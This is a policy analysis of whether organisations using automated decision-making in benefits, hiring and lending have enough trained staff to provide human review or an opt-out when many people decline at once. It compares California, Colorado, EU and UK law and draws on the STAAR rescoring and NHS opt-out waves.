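# Can Organisations Still Provide Human Review When Many People Decline AI Processing at Once?

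## What it means to decline AI processing, and what human fallback is

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to influence an official's or manager's decision, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant a loan or invite an applicant to interview. In 2024, 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using it, as did 10 per cent of large ones. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives those figures in the draft impact assessment for its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), and notes that many organisations class their systems as "decision support" instead. Public bodies use automation much more, and the ICO puts the number of people affected in the millions. It also cites a survey in which 91 per cent of UK adults had concerns about computers making important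 decisions without human input.

Lawmakers have responded to that concern by promising opt-outs and human review. An opt-out is a person's refusal, before a decision is made, to have an automated system make it. In human review, a person reconsiders, on request, a decision that an automated system has already made or shaped.

The US government covered both opting out and human fallback in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Under the principle *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, people should be able to opt out in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", which depends on what they can reasonably expect in the context. They should also have quick access to a person if the system fails, makes an error, or produces a result they want to contest. Unusually, the Blueprint also addresses staffing. Systems that have a greater effect on people's rights and opportunities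 should have more staff, and the human process should remain available for as long as the automated one is in use. Organisations should publish how many requests they receive and how long people wait, including the longest wait. The Blueprint was not binding, and The Hill reported at the time that companies could adopt or ignore it.

### A benefit claim and a job application

*Universal Credit and automated decision making* traces how eligibility checks, entitlement, payment calculations and fraud detection moved from officials to automated systems in Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Claimants apply online, though a person could take the claim by telephone or at a desk instead. A claimant who needs money before the first payment can ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, scores these requests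 for fraud risk before paying, using a machine-learning classifier described in its public record of the *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Requests that score above a threshold go to DWP staff, according to *Good decision making* in the barristers' magazine Counsel. The model therefore selects the cases that staff decide. Over three years, staff rejected around 7,000 of the requests it had flagged, Civil Service World reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

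Later her income records may conflict with what she declared. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, gives such a mismatch as an example of when an automated welfare system should hand a case to a human operator. If the decision goes against her, she can ask the DWP to reconsider it and then appeal to an independent tribunal.

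A job application is a shorter process, with fewer points where a person could step in. The ICO describes a typical one in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. Software looks for certain words, skills or qualifications, and scores, ranks or filters the application. A high score may lead to an interview with the hiring manager, while a score below the threshold may lead to rejection before any recruiter has seen the application. A person could read the application in place of the software, check the score before it takes effect, or reconsider the rejection if the applicant asks. The applicant can also report a concern to the ICO.

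The check before the score takes effect is the one most likely to be a formality. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager sees every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green rating. She has been trained to review all the candidates, but she reads only the greens and some of the ambers, and rejects the reds after a glance. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. In 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers about their recruitment tools. Most thought they were unlikely to be making automated decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of them probably were (*What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?*). An employer that believes its managers already decide has little reason to plan for applicants who ask for a human decision. The ICO did find that many employers had ordinary procedures for contesting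 a rejection, which they could build on (*How are employers automating their recruitment processes?*).

### Four ways to decline

People who object to automated processing can do four different things, and the cost to the organisation differs a good deal.

Opting out beforehand creates the most work per case, because staff must make the whole decision from the original papers. Anyone the system would have processed can opt out this way, including people it would have approved.

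The group of people who could ask for human review after a decision is smaller than the group who could decline AI processing beforehand. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats contesting as an attempt to alter a past decision, which becomes relevant when that decision was unfavourable. The reviewer has a file and a result to start from, but the organisation's own staff still have to do the work. The ICO distinguishes this review from human involvement while the decision is being made. Under its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), spot checks by staff do not satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person must initiate it.

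Both acts have some basis in European law. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) identifies a formal right to contest in Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and notes that one can read Article 22(1) more broadly, as a right to object to automated decisions in the first place.

When someone appeals to an outside body such as a tribunal, the case joins the tribunal's queue and its judges decide it. The organisation's staff still have to assemble the file and answer the challenge, and they get the case back if the tribunal orders a fresh decision.

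The last way to decline is not to take part at all, which creates no work for staff. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, from the law firm Browne Jacobson, cites a survey in which 29 per cent of jobseekers said they would drop out of a recruitment process over perceived overuse of AI. This is an industry survey of intentions, reported second-hand, so it is poor evidence of how many people actually leave. Some people also drop out without choosing to. The White House cites a Colorado unemployment benefits system that required a smartphone for identity checks and had no human option readily available, so many people could not get their benefits. Neither group appears in a log of review requests, so an organisation that measures demand by that log will miss them. If it then opens a convenient human route, some of them may return and add to staff workload.

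Collective opt-out here means many people taking either of the first two courses in the same short period, whether someone organised them or one event prompted them.

### Oversight and fallback

Human fallback means that people do the work in place of the AI system, whereas human oversight means that they watch or approve a system that keeps running. The EDPS defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. One operator can oversee thousands of decisions a day by sampling them or waiting for alerts, but nobody can make that many a day from the original papers.

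Evidence that people check an AI's outputs is easily mistaken for evidence that they could do the work without it. The ICO's impact assessment cites a government survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. These answers do not show whether the people checking could produce the outputs themselves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) makes the same point about software maintenance, where staff review changes with the help of an automated checker. Neither the presence of reviewers in a process diagram nor their good performance while the checker is working establishes that they could find the errors without it.

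Economists have begun to model human fallback as something a firm pays for. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a worker who steps in when the AI fails, meets a case outside its domain or is unavailable. Giving that worker enough practice to stay skilled lowers output now, since the AI often does the job better. Organisations also need such a worker when people decline AI processing. Better AI should make breakdowns and out-of-domain cases rarer, but people can still refuse a system that never fails.

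### What fallback capacity consists of

Fallback capacity is the number of decisions per week that people could take over at an acceptable standard while still doing their other work. It has five parts.

An organisation needs enough people in each role the decision passes through. Gan and Gan give an example from academic peer review. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8 per cent. The organisers more than doubled the number of reviewers, but the number of area chairs, who reconcile the reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9 per cent. The average load per area chair rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. A benefits office that can call on fifty people to read files but has only three who may sign decisions has a worse version of the same problem.

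Those people need the skill to decide without the AI. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, argues that people build this skill by working through cases, not by approving them, and that a client cannot tell when it is missing because the AI has made all the output look good. (Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, so has a commercial interest in the subject.) The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* proposes testing whether the human "could still do the job without the AI". A plan to retrain people when the need arises does not meet this test. In Gan and Gan's example, new training takes four periods to have any effect, and staff lose 10 per cent of their capability each period. To stay at the required level throughout, the organisation has to start with about 37 per cent more capability than it needs.

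Authority to override the system is the part of human fallback most often granted on paper but withheld in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support, and advisers could formally override it. The EDPS reports that advisers had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The White House describes a hospital whose software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. She found out about the error, but her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

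Reviewers also need access to the evidence, because if they see only the score, they have nothing to check it against. In its draft guidance, the ICO asks organisations to give reviewers all the relevant data and original facts the system used, and to have them consider anything the affected person adds.

The fifth part is a procedure that works without the AI. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for deciding which tasks to leave with people, includes a checklist that covers whether a manual backup exists, how many hours of downtime the organisation could tolerate, and which other automated systems depend on this one. These are the right questions, but the backup field takes only yes or no, so an office with an old paper form and two people who remember how to use it can truthfully answer yes. The procedure also has to put the reviewer's decision into effect. Under the Blueprint, the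 new decision should reach every component of the automated system, and the organisation should undo the consequences of the old one.

The scarcest of these parts limits fallback capacity. An organisation with forty trained caseworkers has no fallback capacity if they lack the authority to change a result. Comparable lists of conditions for oversight leave out the number of reviewers and requests. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. A single reviewer facing ten thousand requests could meet all four.

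### Why the promise may fail when people use it

The central argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The promise of human review assumes spare staff, meaning people whose other work can wait. The sections on what organisations owe to people who decline, and on how many reviewers a wave of refusals would need, test this.
2. Automation removes spare staff, either by cutting posts or by letting skills lapse. The sections on whether staff can still decide without the AI, and on the human alternative in hiring, test this.
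3. Requests can arrive together. The section on how many people will decline, and how suddenly, tests this.
4. So the promise may fail when people use it most. The sections on benefits systems that had to return cases to people, on surges in demand for benefits staff, and on keeping review real as the queue grows look for cases where it did or did not.

The second premise is the least secure as a generalisation. Some evidence supports it. The ICO observes that recruitment tools "are explicitly designed to reduce human labour", and *AI Debris* (2026) warns that withdrawing an AI system does not bring back the staff and judgement it displaced. But some automation removes very little human work. According to GB News, in *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions*, a DWP tool that matches a claimant's health condition to a standard list had handled more than 780,000 cases and saved 42,500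 staff hours. That is a little over three minutes a case, and a human agent is still involved afterwards. If all those claimants had refused the tool, the DWP could probably have coped. The White House also noted in 2022 that the older paper and telephone routes to government benefits were generally still in place. The premise applies where software has taken over a whole decision and the organisation has since cut back the old route.

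The third premise can fail too. If requests arrive a few at a time, at a steady rate, a small team is enough. And if the law gives the organisation some weeks to answer, a burst lasting one day does much less damage than one lasting a month. This is why the conclusion is worded with "may". Whether it holds for a particular organisation depends on numbers that few organisations have worked out, which is why the comparison with banks is relevant.

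### What a stress test is

A bank lends or invests most of its customers' deposits and keeps enough cash and easily sold assets to meet ordinary withdrawals. This works because few customers want their money back on an ordinary day. If a great many want it in the same week, a bank that looked sound can run out of cash. Regulators use stress tests to check banks in advance. They specify a severe but plausible event, such as a deep recession with a fall in house prices, and the bank or the regulator calculates whether the bank would get through it. They don't have to predict that the event will happen. A related international rule requires large banks to hold enough easily sold assets to cover thirty days of heavy withdrawals.

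A deployer, the organisation that uses an automated system to make or shape decisions, is in a similar position. It has promised human attention to everyone its system decides about, but employs only enough reviewers for the few who normally ask. Even if it has answered those few promptly for years, that doesn't show it could handle many more requests. Like the bank, it can assume a severe week, compare the requests with the staff available (the coverage ratio, which a later section calculates), and then test the result with a live drill.

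Unlike depositors, who all want their money, people who decline automated systems may want different things. The White House lists several reasons for declining: the system may be flawed or biased, inaccessible, inconvenient or out of service, or it may have replaced a paper process people were used to. One claimant wants an official to correct a wrong income figure, which might take ten minutes and no judgement. Another cannot use the website and would be content with a telephone line, even if software still made the decision. A third objects to any machine scoring her at all, so a reviewer who begins by looking at the score does not meet her request. A thousand refusals may therefore require a thousand full human decisions or far fewer, and a deployer cannot decide how much reserve capacity it needs until it knows which kinds of request it is likely to get.

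## Establishing what is owed to people who decline

The law largely decides how many people can ask an organisation for a human decision, and how quickly the organisation must answer them. So for each kind of decision it automates, an organisation has to record who may refuse or seek review, at what stage, how long staff have to respond, and what standard their work must meet.

An invented letting company will help in comparing the laws. Its software decides 10,000 rental applications a month and rejects 2,000 of them.

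### California: an opt-out or an appeal

The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted its rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) in July 2025 as part of a package of regulations. The package took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT rules.

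The rules give people a right to opt out of ADMT that makes a "significant decision" about them, meaning one that provides or denies housing, education, work, health care or financial services. As Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026), written for a privacy professionals' association, the business must tell people about this right when or before it collects their data, and must describe how it will make decisions about those who opt out. All 10,000 of the letting company's monthly applicants could therefore refuse. If someone opts out after the software has started on their data, the business has 15 business days to stop, but the regulations set no deadline for the human decision that follows. The ban on retaliating against people who opt out might prohibit deliberately delaying their human review, though the rule is too new for anyone to have tested that.

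A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Applicants then cannot stop the software from deciding about them, but they can ask for a review afterwards. The 8,000 applicants the software accepts each month have little reason to appeal, so the company's likely maximum falls from 10,000 cases a month to 2,000. The company also has 10 business days to confirm each request and 45 calendar days to answer it, which it can extend to 90 if it explains the delay. A business that is short of staff will normally prefer the appeal, but an appeal does very little for an applicant who objects to being scored by a machine at all.

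A business can also owe neither if its staff really make the decisions, because California counts a system as ADMT only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. At the letting company, people would have to do this for all 10,000 applications every month, whether or not anyone objected. The manager in the ICO's case study, who rejects the red-rated candidates after a glance, would not meet the second requirement.

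Job applicants may get neither the opt-out nor the appeal. California's regulations exempt automated decision-making technology that an employer or college uses in hiring or admission decisions solely to assess someone's ability to perform, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. California does not require an employer relying on this exemption to give rejected applicants a human reviewer, so the employer has little legal reason to keep any reviewers.

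### Colorado: review after an adverse outcome

For decisions made from 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* entitles a person who suffers an adverse outcome to "an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration", to the extent commercially reasonable. It contains no opt-out. The state's older privacy rules, in the Code of Colorado Regulations' *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-9.03*, refer to a right to opt out of profiling that feeds into decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but this right does not help job applicants, because the Colorado Privacy Act's definition of a consumer excludes them.

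An adverse outcome can be a rejection, or a materially worse price or other terms that are likely to limit someone's access to the service. If the letting company accepts 1,000 applicants a month but asks them for a deposit they may be unable to pay, the number who could seek review rises from 2,000 to 3,000. The law also covers tools that only help a person decide, provided the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. An employer therefore cannot avoid the law simply by having a recruiter approve the ranking. Under the adopted rules, a score the recruiter saw is presumed to have influenced the decision.

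The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The statute then sets four conditions:

1. The reviewer considers relevant, available primary evidence.
2. The reviewer has training in how to conduct the review.
3. The reviewer does not default to the system's output.
4. The reviewer has enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the main factors behind it.

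The list does not include time. A reviewer with authority, training, a full file and only four minutes per case might meet the first, second and fourth conditions but would find the third very hard to meet.

The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, but they were not yet final on 3 December. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that a deployer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist" in it. The deployer also has up to 30 days after the decision to send the notice telling the person about these rights. A rejected tenant could therefore wait 75 days for an answer, plus however long she took to ask, and by then the flat would almost certainly have been let to someone else.

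The bar on AI assistance rules out the obvious way to get through a queue faster, but its scope depends on the definition of ADMT. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) applied the bar to ADMT, and the statute excludes from that term any tool that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. If the adopted rule keeps the same wording, reviewers could probably still use software to translate a letter or organise a file, as long as it did not score the case.

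The August draft also affects how long each review takes. Where feasible, the reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did, which constrains small firms. The reviewer must give reasons specific to the evidence, and the deployer must record who reviewed the case, when they did so, what training they had and what evidence they used.

Some requests would need much less work under the draft. If someone corrects a wrong fact, the deployer re-runs the decision with the right one. If the system malfunctioned, the review may consist of repairing it and repeating the process, so one repair could settle many complaints about the same fault. Staff would usually have to weigh new evidence person by person only where the system lacked relevant information or considered the wrong things. A deployer that sorts requests this way as they arrive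 will find out early how many full reviews it owes.

### Whether a surge could excuse a refusal

The phrase "commercially reasonable" could turn a shortage of reviewers into a reason not to review. The August draft lists seven factors for applying it, and no single one is decisive:

- the type of review required
- the magnitude of the harm
- whether the outcome can be reversed
- the value of looking at the primary evidence
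- the deployer's size and capacity
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers

The fifth and seventh factors are about fallback capacity, and marginal cost also rises once reviewers work overtime. Industry seems to have wanted something like this. SIFMA's *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026* (2026), from the securities industry's trade association, describes the draft's deadlines and its treatment of "commercially reasonable" as in line with the association's earlier recommendations. The department revised the rules after August, so a deployer should use the factors in the November text.

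Under the August wording, a deployer could argue that a surge makes human review unreasonable, but it would have to prove this with specific evidence. Where the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumes that review is reasonable unless the deployer shows that review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. One of the draft's examples applies this presumption to a landlord who declines to renew a lease.

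Suppose the letting company has four reviewers who together complete 60 reviews a week, or about 385 in 45 days, and 1,000 rejected applicants ask for review at once. If the presumption covers them, the company must show that it cannot possibly complete the other 615 reviews in time. Seven temporary reviewers working at the same rate could do so, which means the company would have to explain why it could not find or afford them. A shop that refuses someone a store card has an easier task. In the draft's example, the reviewer only has to confirm that the system worked and that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold.

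The August draft does not say whether "capacity" means the reviewers a deployer has or the reviewers it ought to have. On a literal reading, a company that dismissed its caseworkers last year owes fewer reviews than a competitor that kept them. The Attorney General could answer that a deployer cannot rely on a shortage it created, and a court might well agree. However, the draft also requires the deployer to suspend the adverse outcome, where possible, until the review is complete. A landlord with a long queue would then have to leave tenants in place while they waited, which is a good reason to employ enough reviewers.

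The state's enforcement rules also give some protection to a deployer that falls behind. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and if the violation is curable, he must first give the deployer notice and 60 days to fix it. That is longer than the deadline for the review, so a deployer could miss the deadline for hundreds of people, receive a notice, clear the backlog and pay no penalty. It loses this protection if it violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. It is unclear whether 600 late reviews after a single event count as one violation or 600. In its appropriation for the Attorney General's department, the legislature assumed that the Act would require an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee there.

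Enforcement is also on hold. The AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 over the predecessor law, SB 24-205, and the US Department of Justice intervened weeks later, AI CERTs reports. The legislature replaced that law in May, but the case continued, and a court order prevents enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, according to Staney. The order does not repeal the duties, so a deployer that waits for the ruling before training anyone would have two weeks to do it.

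### The argument over Colorado's rules

Business groups objected to the timetable, the cost and the amount of detail. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or else staged dates or a grace period. The department had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a statement that does not bind it later. Crenshaw also complained that the department had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs and that several provisions went beyond the statute or could not work in practice. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, objected to the law's reach. Its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemkaing* (2026) points out that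 Colorado covers any output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision, whereas California covers only systems that replace or substantially replace the human decision.

The complaint about time is fair. Adoption on 19 November left deployers 43 days before the law applied, less than the 45 days they have to finish a single review. The complaint about cost also has merit, but without an estimate of how many people will ask for review and how long each case will take, businesses cannot show that the duty is unaffordable, nor can the department show that 45 days is realistic.

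On the other side, EPIC, a privacy campaign group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging stronger rules. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, makes a version of that case in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed in October. Thornhill argues that people need more than an invitation to appeal; they must also be able to identify the grounds for a decision and find out what may be wrong with them. The comment proposes reasons specific to each decision and a record of what the reviewer considered. These changes would make a review more useful to the person who asks for it, but probably slower. If reviews take longer and an organisation adds no reviewers, it can complete fewer of them in 45 days. Neither industry's request for more time nor a better record of each case solves that problem.

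### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, so the prohibition applies even if nobody objects. It also held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by law. Where the exception is contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under EU regulators' guidance, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider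 all the relevant data.

Under the GDPR, organisations have one month to act on a request and can take two more where necessary, "taking into account the complexity and number of the requests". The same time limit applies to the right of access. In its guidelines on that right, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, accepts that a temporary surge in requests, for example after extraordinary publicity, can justify an extension. It does not accept that a large company may extend the deadline merely because it always receives a lot of requests. Applied to human review, that reasoning would let an organisation answer late during a surge but not refuse. This is the main difference from Colorado, where a shortage of reviewers affects whether the organisation owes a review at all.

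The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would rewrite the opening of Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The right to human intervention would remain. If the Parliament and Council adopt the change, more companies could fully automate decisions and would then owe human review to more people. A deployer should therefore check the proposal's status before finalising its figures.

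The UK has already loosened its rules. In February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C, organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result, but the article sets no deadline of its own. Because the new rules make full automation easier to adopt and leave human review on request as the main protection, they depend more than the old rule did on organisations having enough staff to carry out reviews.

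The EU's AI Act adds little for someone who wants a person to decide. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a human alternative for people who decline AI processing. Article 86 gives people affected by certain adverse decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role, but no right to a fresh decision.

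The EU has postponed Articles 14 and 26 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter but depends on that chapter's classification of high-risk systems, so its effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

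### Public bodies, and the missing number

Benefits offices are among the organisations where a failure to provide human review would do the most harm, but the American laws may not cover them. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. Colorado's law has no size threshold, applies to nonprofits, and includes decisions about "essential government services and public benefits", but it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado". A contractor that decides eligibility for the state clearly fits that definition. It is doubtful that a state agency does, but a cautious agency would plan as if the law applied.

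The Act also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover a fraud score like the one the DWP applies to benefit advances. But American benefit claimants have older rights to a hearing, which the Supreme Court based on the Constitution in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

The GDPR, UK law and the AI Act all apply to public bodies. A European benefits agency often relies on the GDPR's third exception, which covers automated decisions authorised by law. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify human intervention as one of them, so the agency has to check national legislation to see whether it must provide human review.

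None of these laws requires a minimum number of reviewers or a ratio of reviewers to decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest. It requires two competent people to separately confirm each match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, however many matches there are, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The non-binding 2022 Blueprint did link staffing to a system's effects. A deployer with one trained reviewer could comply with every law in the table below as long as few people asked for human review.

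| Law | Right | Trigger | Deadline | Standard | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, opt-out | Refuse ADMT for a significant decision | Before the decision, or while processing continues | 15 business days to stop processing already begun; none for the human decision | The alternative process described in the notice | Offer a human appeal; hiring and admissions exemption; real human involvement |
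| California, appeal | Have a person reconsider | After the decision | 10 business days to confirm; 45 days to answer, extendable to 90 | Reviewer who understands the output and can overturn the decision | Hiring and admissions exemption; real human involvement |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Meaningful human review and reconsideration | Adverse outcome that ADMT materially influenced | 10 days to confirm; 45 to finish | Authority to override, plus the four statutory conditions | "To the extent commercially reasonable"; exemptions for some sectors; 60 days to cure |
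| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention, a hearing for one's view, and contest | Solely automated decision with legal or similar effects, under contract or consent | One month, extendable by two | Reviewer with authority and competence to change the result | A law authorising the decision may provide other safeguards |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Information, representations, human intervention and contest | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | None in Article 22C | Intervention by a person, at the individual's request | Meaningful human involvement in the original decision |
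| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation only | Adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system | None stated | Clear and meaningful account of the system's role | Other EU law already gives the right; high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 |

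## Estimating how many people will decline, and how suddenly

The law sets the largest number of people who could ask for a human decision. An organisation also has to estimate how many will ask in an ordinary week (the normal rate) and how many might ask in a very bad one (the severe rate).

California has to estimate the cost of major regulations, but two of its estimates give no opt-out rate for the ADMT rules that could serve as a starting figure. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) costed a draft of the rules for the state's privacy agency. They reasoned that businesses already have a system for people who opt out of the sale of their data, and would only need to extend it. They allowed each business 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time in the first year, at a cost of about $22,000 to $33,000, and less in later years. They allowed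 no time for reviewers. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, puts the cost of the whole package of regulations at $4.8 billion over ten years and refers readers to a longer statement of reasons for details.

When someone opts out of ADMT, a person has to make the decision instead, whereas software can stop the sale of someone's data. If 1 per cent of the letting company's 10,000 monthly applicants opted out and each of their applications took half an hour, staff would spend 600 hours a year on them, about twice the developer time in the state's estimate.

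### The closest direct case: school tests in Texas

There is no known case of human review breaking down because too many people refused an automated decision system. The closest example is in Texas, which began using software in December 2023 to score most written answers on STAAR, its school tests. Parents and school districts can ask for a person to rescore a test. Texas pupils took more than 3 million reading tests in the 2024–25 school year, and by late July the state had received requests to rescore about 21,600 of them, or 0.7 per cent, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Scores changed on 28 per cent of those tests.

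The Dallas school district sent in 5,420 tests, a quarter of the state's total. The state charges $50 for each score that stays the same, and 65 per cent of the Dallas scores did, so the district presumably owed about $175,000. A Dallas principal doubted that parents at his school, most of them on low incomes, would risk $50 themselves. Most of the Dallas requests were probably made only because the district was willing to pay.

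Staff had to do extra work for every request, and results arrived weeks after school had ended. Some pupils spent those weeks thinking they had failed. But the delay isn't evidence that the state ran out of scorers. In nearby Arlington, the August school ratings left out 4,370 rescoring requests, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported, and FOX 4's *Arlington ISD claims error with TEA caused lower-than-expected school ratings* attributes this to a submission error. Nor were all the requests aimed at the software, since the state's education agency told one superintendent that they covered answers scored by people too. (The 27,200 scores that Texas raised in 2026 are a separate matter. According to The Texas Tribune, they came from a routine annual review of answers that the automated scoring engine had not scored.)

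The agency estimated that using only people would take four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Requests on 0.7 per cent of tests created far less work than that. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* sets out a policy under which people have automatically rescored near-miss essays since December 2025. The agency changed that month's reporting dates to allow for the rescoring. It can forecast this extra work from the scores, but it could not forecast requests from districts that way.

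### Two analogies: body scanners and health records

Two other well-documented waves of refusal provide evidence by analogy of how many people refuse something when they can, and how quickly. In both, people refused something other than an automated decision.

On 24 November 2010, the day before Thanksgiving, a loosely organised protest called National Opt-Out Day urged US air passengers to refuse body scanners and ask for a pat-down. The protest did not cause long queues. A large one could have, because a pat-down took four minutes or longer and a scan as little as ten seconds, according to PBS NewsHour's *Few delays for Thanksgiving fliers despite opt out TSA protest*. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, published running totals in *Airport Travel Time Status Updates for 11/24/2010* (2010). They showed 39 refusals among 47,000 passengers in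 Atlanta, 113 among about 50,000 in Los Angeles and 300 among 56,000 in Boston. The TSA said Boston's number was lower than on a normal day. At four minutes each, Boston's pat-downs took about 20 hours of staff time, spread over the whole airport.

The TSA divided refusals by everyone who flew, but only passengers selected for a scanner could refuse it. SmarterTravel's *National Opt-Out Day* cites a TSA figure that 1 to 3 per cent of travellers were selected, and says travellers generally agreed that staff had roped off most of the scanners. (The TSA denied any coordinated effort to reduce opt-outs.) If 3 per cent of Boston's passengers were selected, the 300 who refused were 18 per cent of those who had the choice. This estimate is rough, because Boston may well have selected more. By comparison, more than 98 per cent of passengers chose the scanner in early tests, according to The Christian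 Science Monitor's *TSA screenings at airports too invasive*. The protest failed to disrupt airports, but it is poor evidence that few people wanted to refuse.

The wave in England was much larger. In May 2021 the government announced that it would collect the records held by GPs (family doctors) in a central database for planning and research, unless patients opted out. About 107,000 people registered a national opt-out that month and nearly 1.3 million in June (Kelly, *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*). In one month in late 2018, the increase had been 260 (use MY data, *National Data Opt-Out updated figures*, 2021). Tazare, Henderson and colleagues found that the share of registered patients who had opted out rose from 2.77 to 4.97 per cent between the end of May and the end of June (*NHS national data opt-outs*, 2024). It reached 5.39 per cent in November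 and had barely changed by January 2024, when it was 5.40 per cent.

How much work this made for staff depended on which form a patient used. Patients could register the national opt-out themselves through a central service, but practice staff had to process "Type 1" opt-outs, which kept records from leaving the GP practice for anything except the patient's care. The national figures do not include Type 1 opt-outs. Processing these forms required no judgement, but staff still fell behind. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that the doctors' union, the British Medical Association, had asked the government to relieve practices of this work. In a July letter to GPs, *GP Data for Planning and Research* (Churchill, 2021), the health minister acknowledged the burden and promised that collection would not start until the backlog of opt-outs was clear.

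An earlier NHS scheme, care.data, is the clearest example of an organisation offering a refusal it could not carry out. Patients could object from early 2014. Digital Health's *Delay to 700,000 patient opt-outs* (2015) reports that, more than a year later, the Health and Social Care Information Centre had acted on none of an estimated 700,000 objections to its sharing of identifiable data, and said it lacked the "resources or processes" for so many. It also feared that the objections, as worded, might stop patients being invited to health screening. The Information Commissioner found that the delay broke data protection law, according to Digital Health's *Patient opt-outs actioned by January* (2015). The true number of objections was 1.2 million, according to Pulse, and the centre began to honour them only in April 2016. The centre lacked a working procedure, so the case is weak evidence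 of how trained reviewers would cope with a surge.

Good public counts of people refusing facial recognition at airports or AI in clinics are hard to find, so neither setting can yet help estimate what share of people will decline.

### Why few people usually ask

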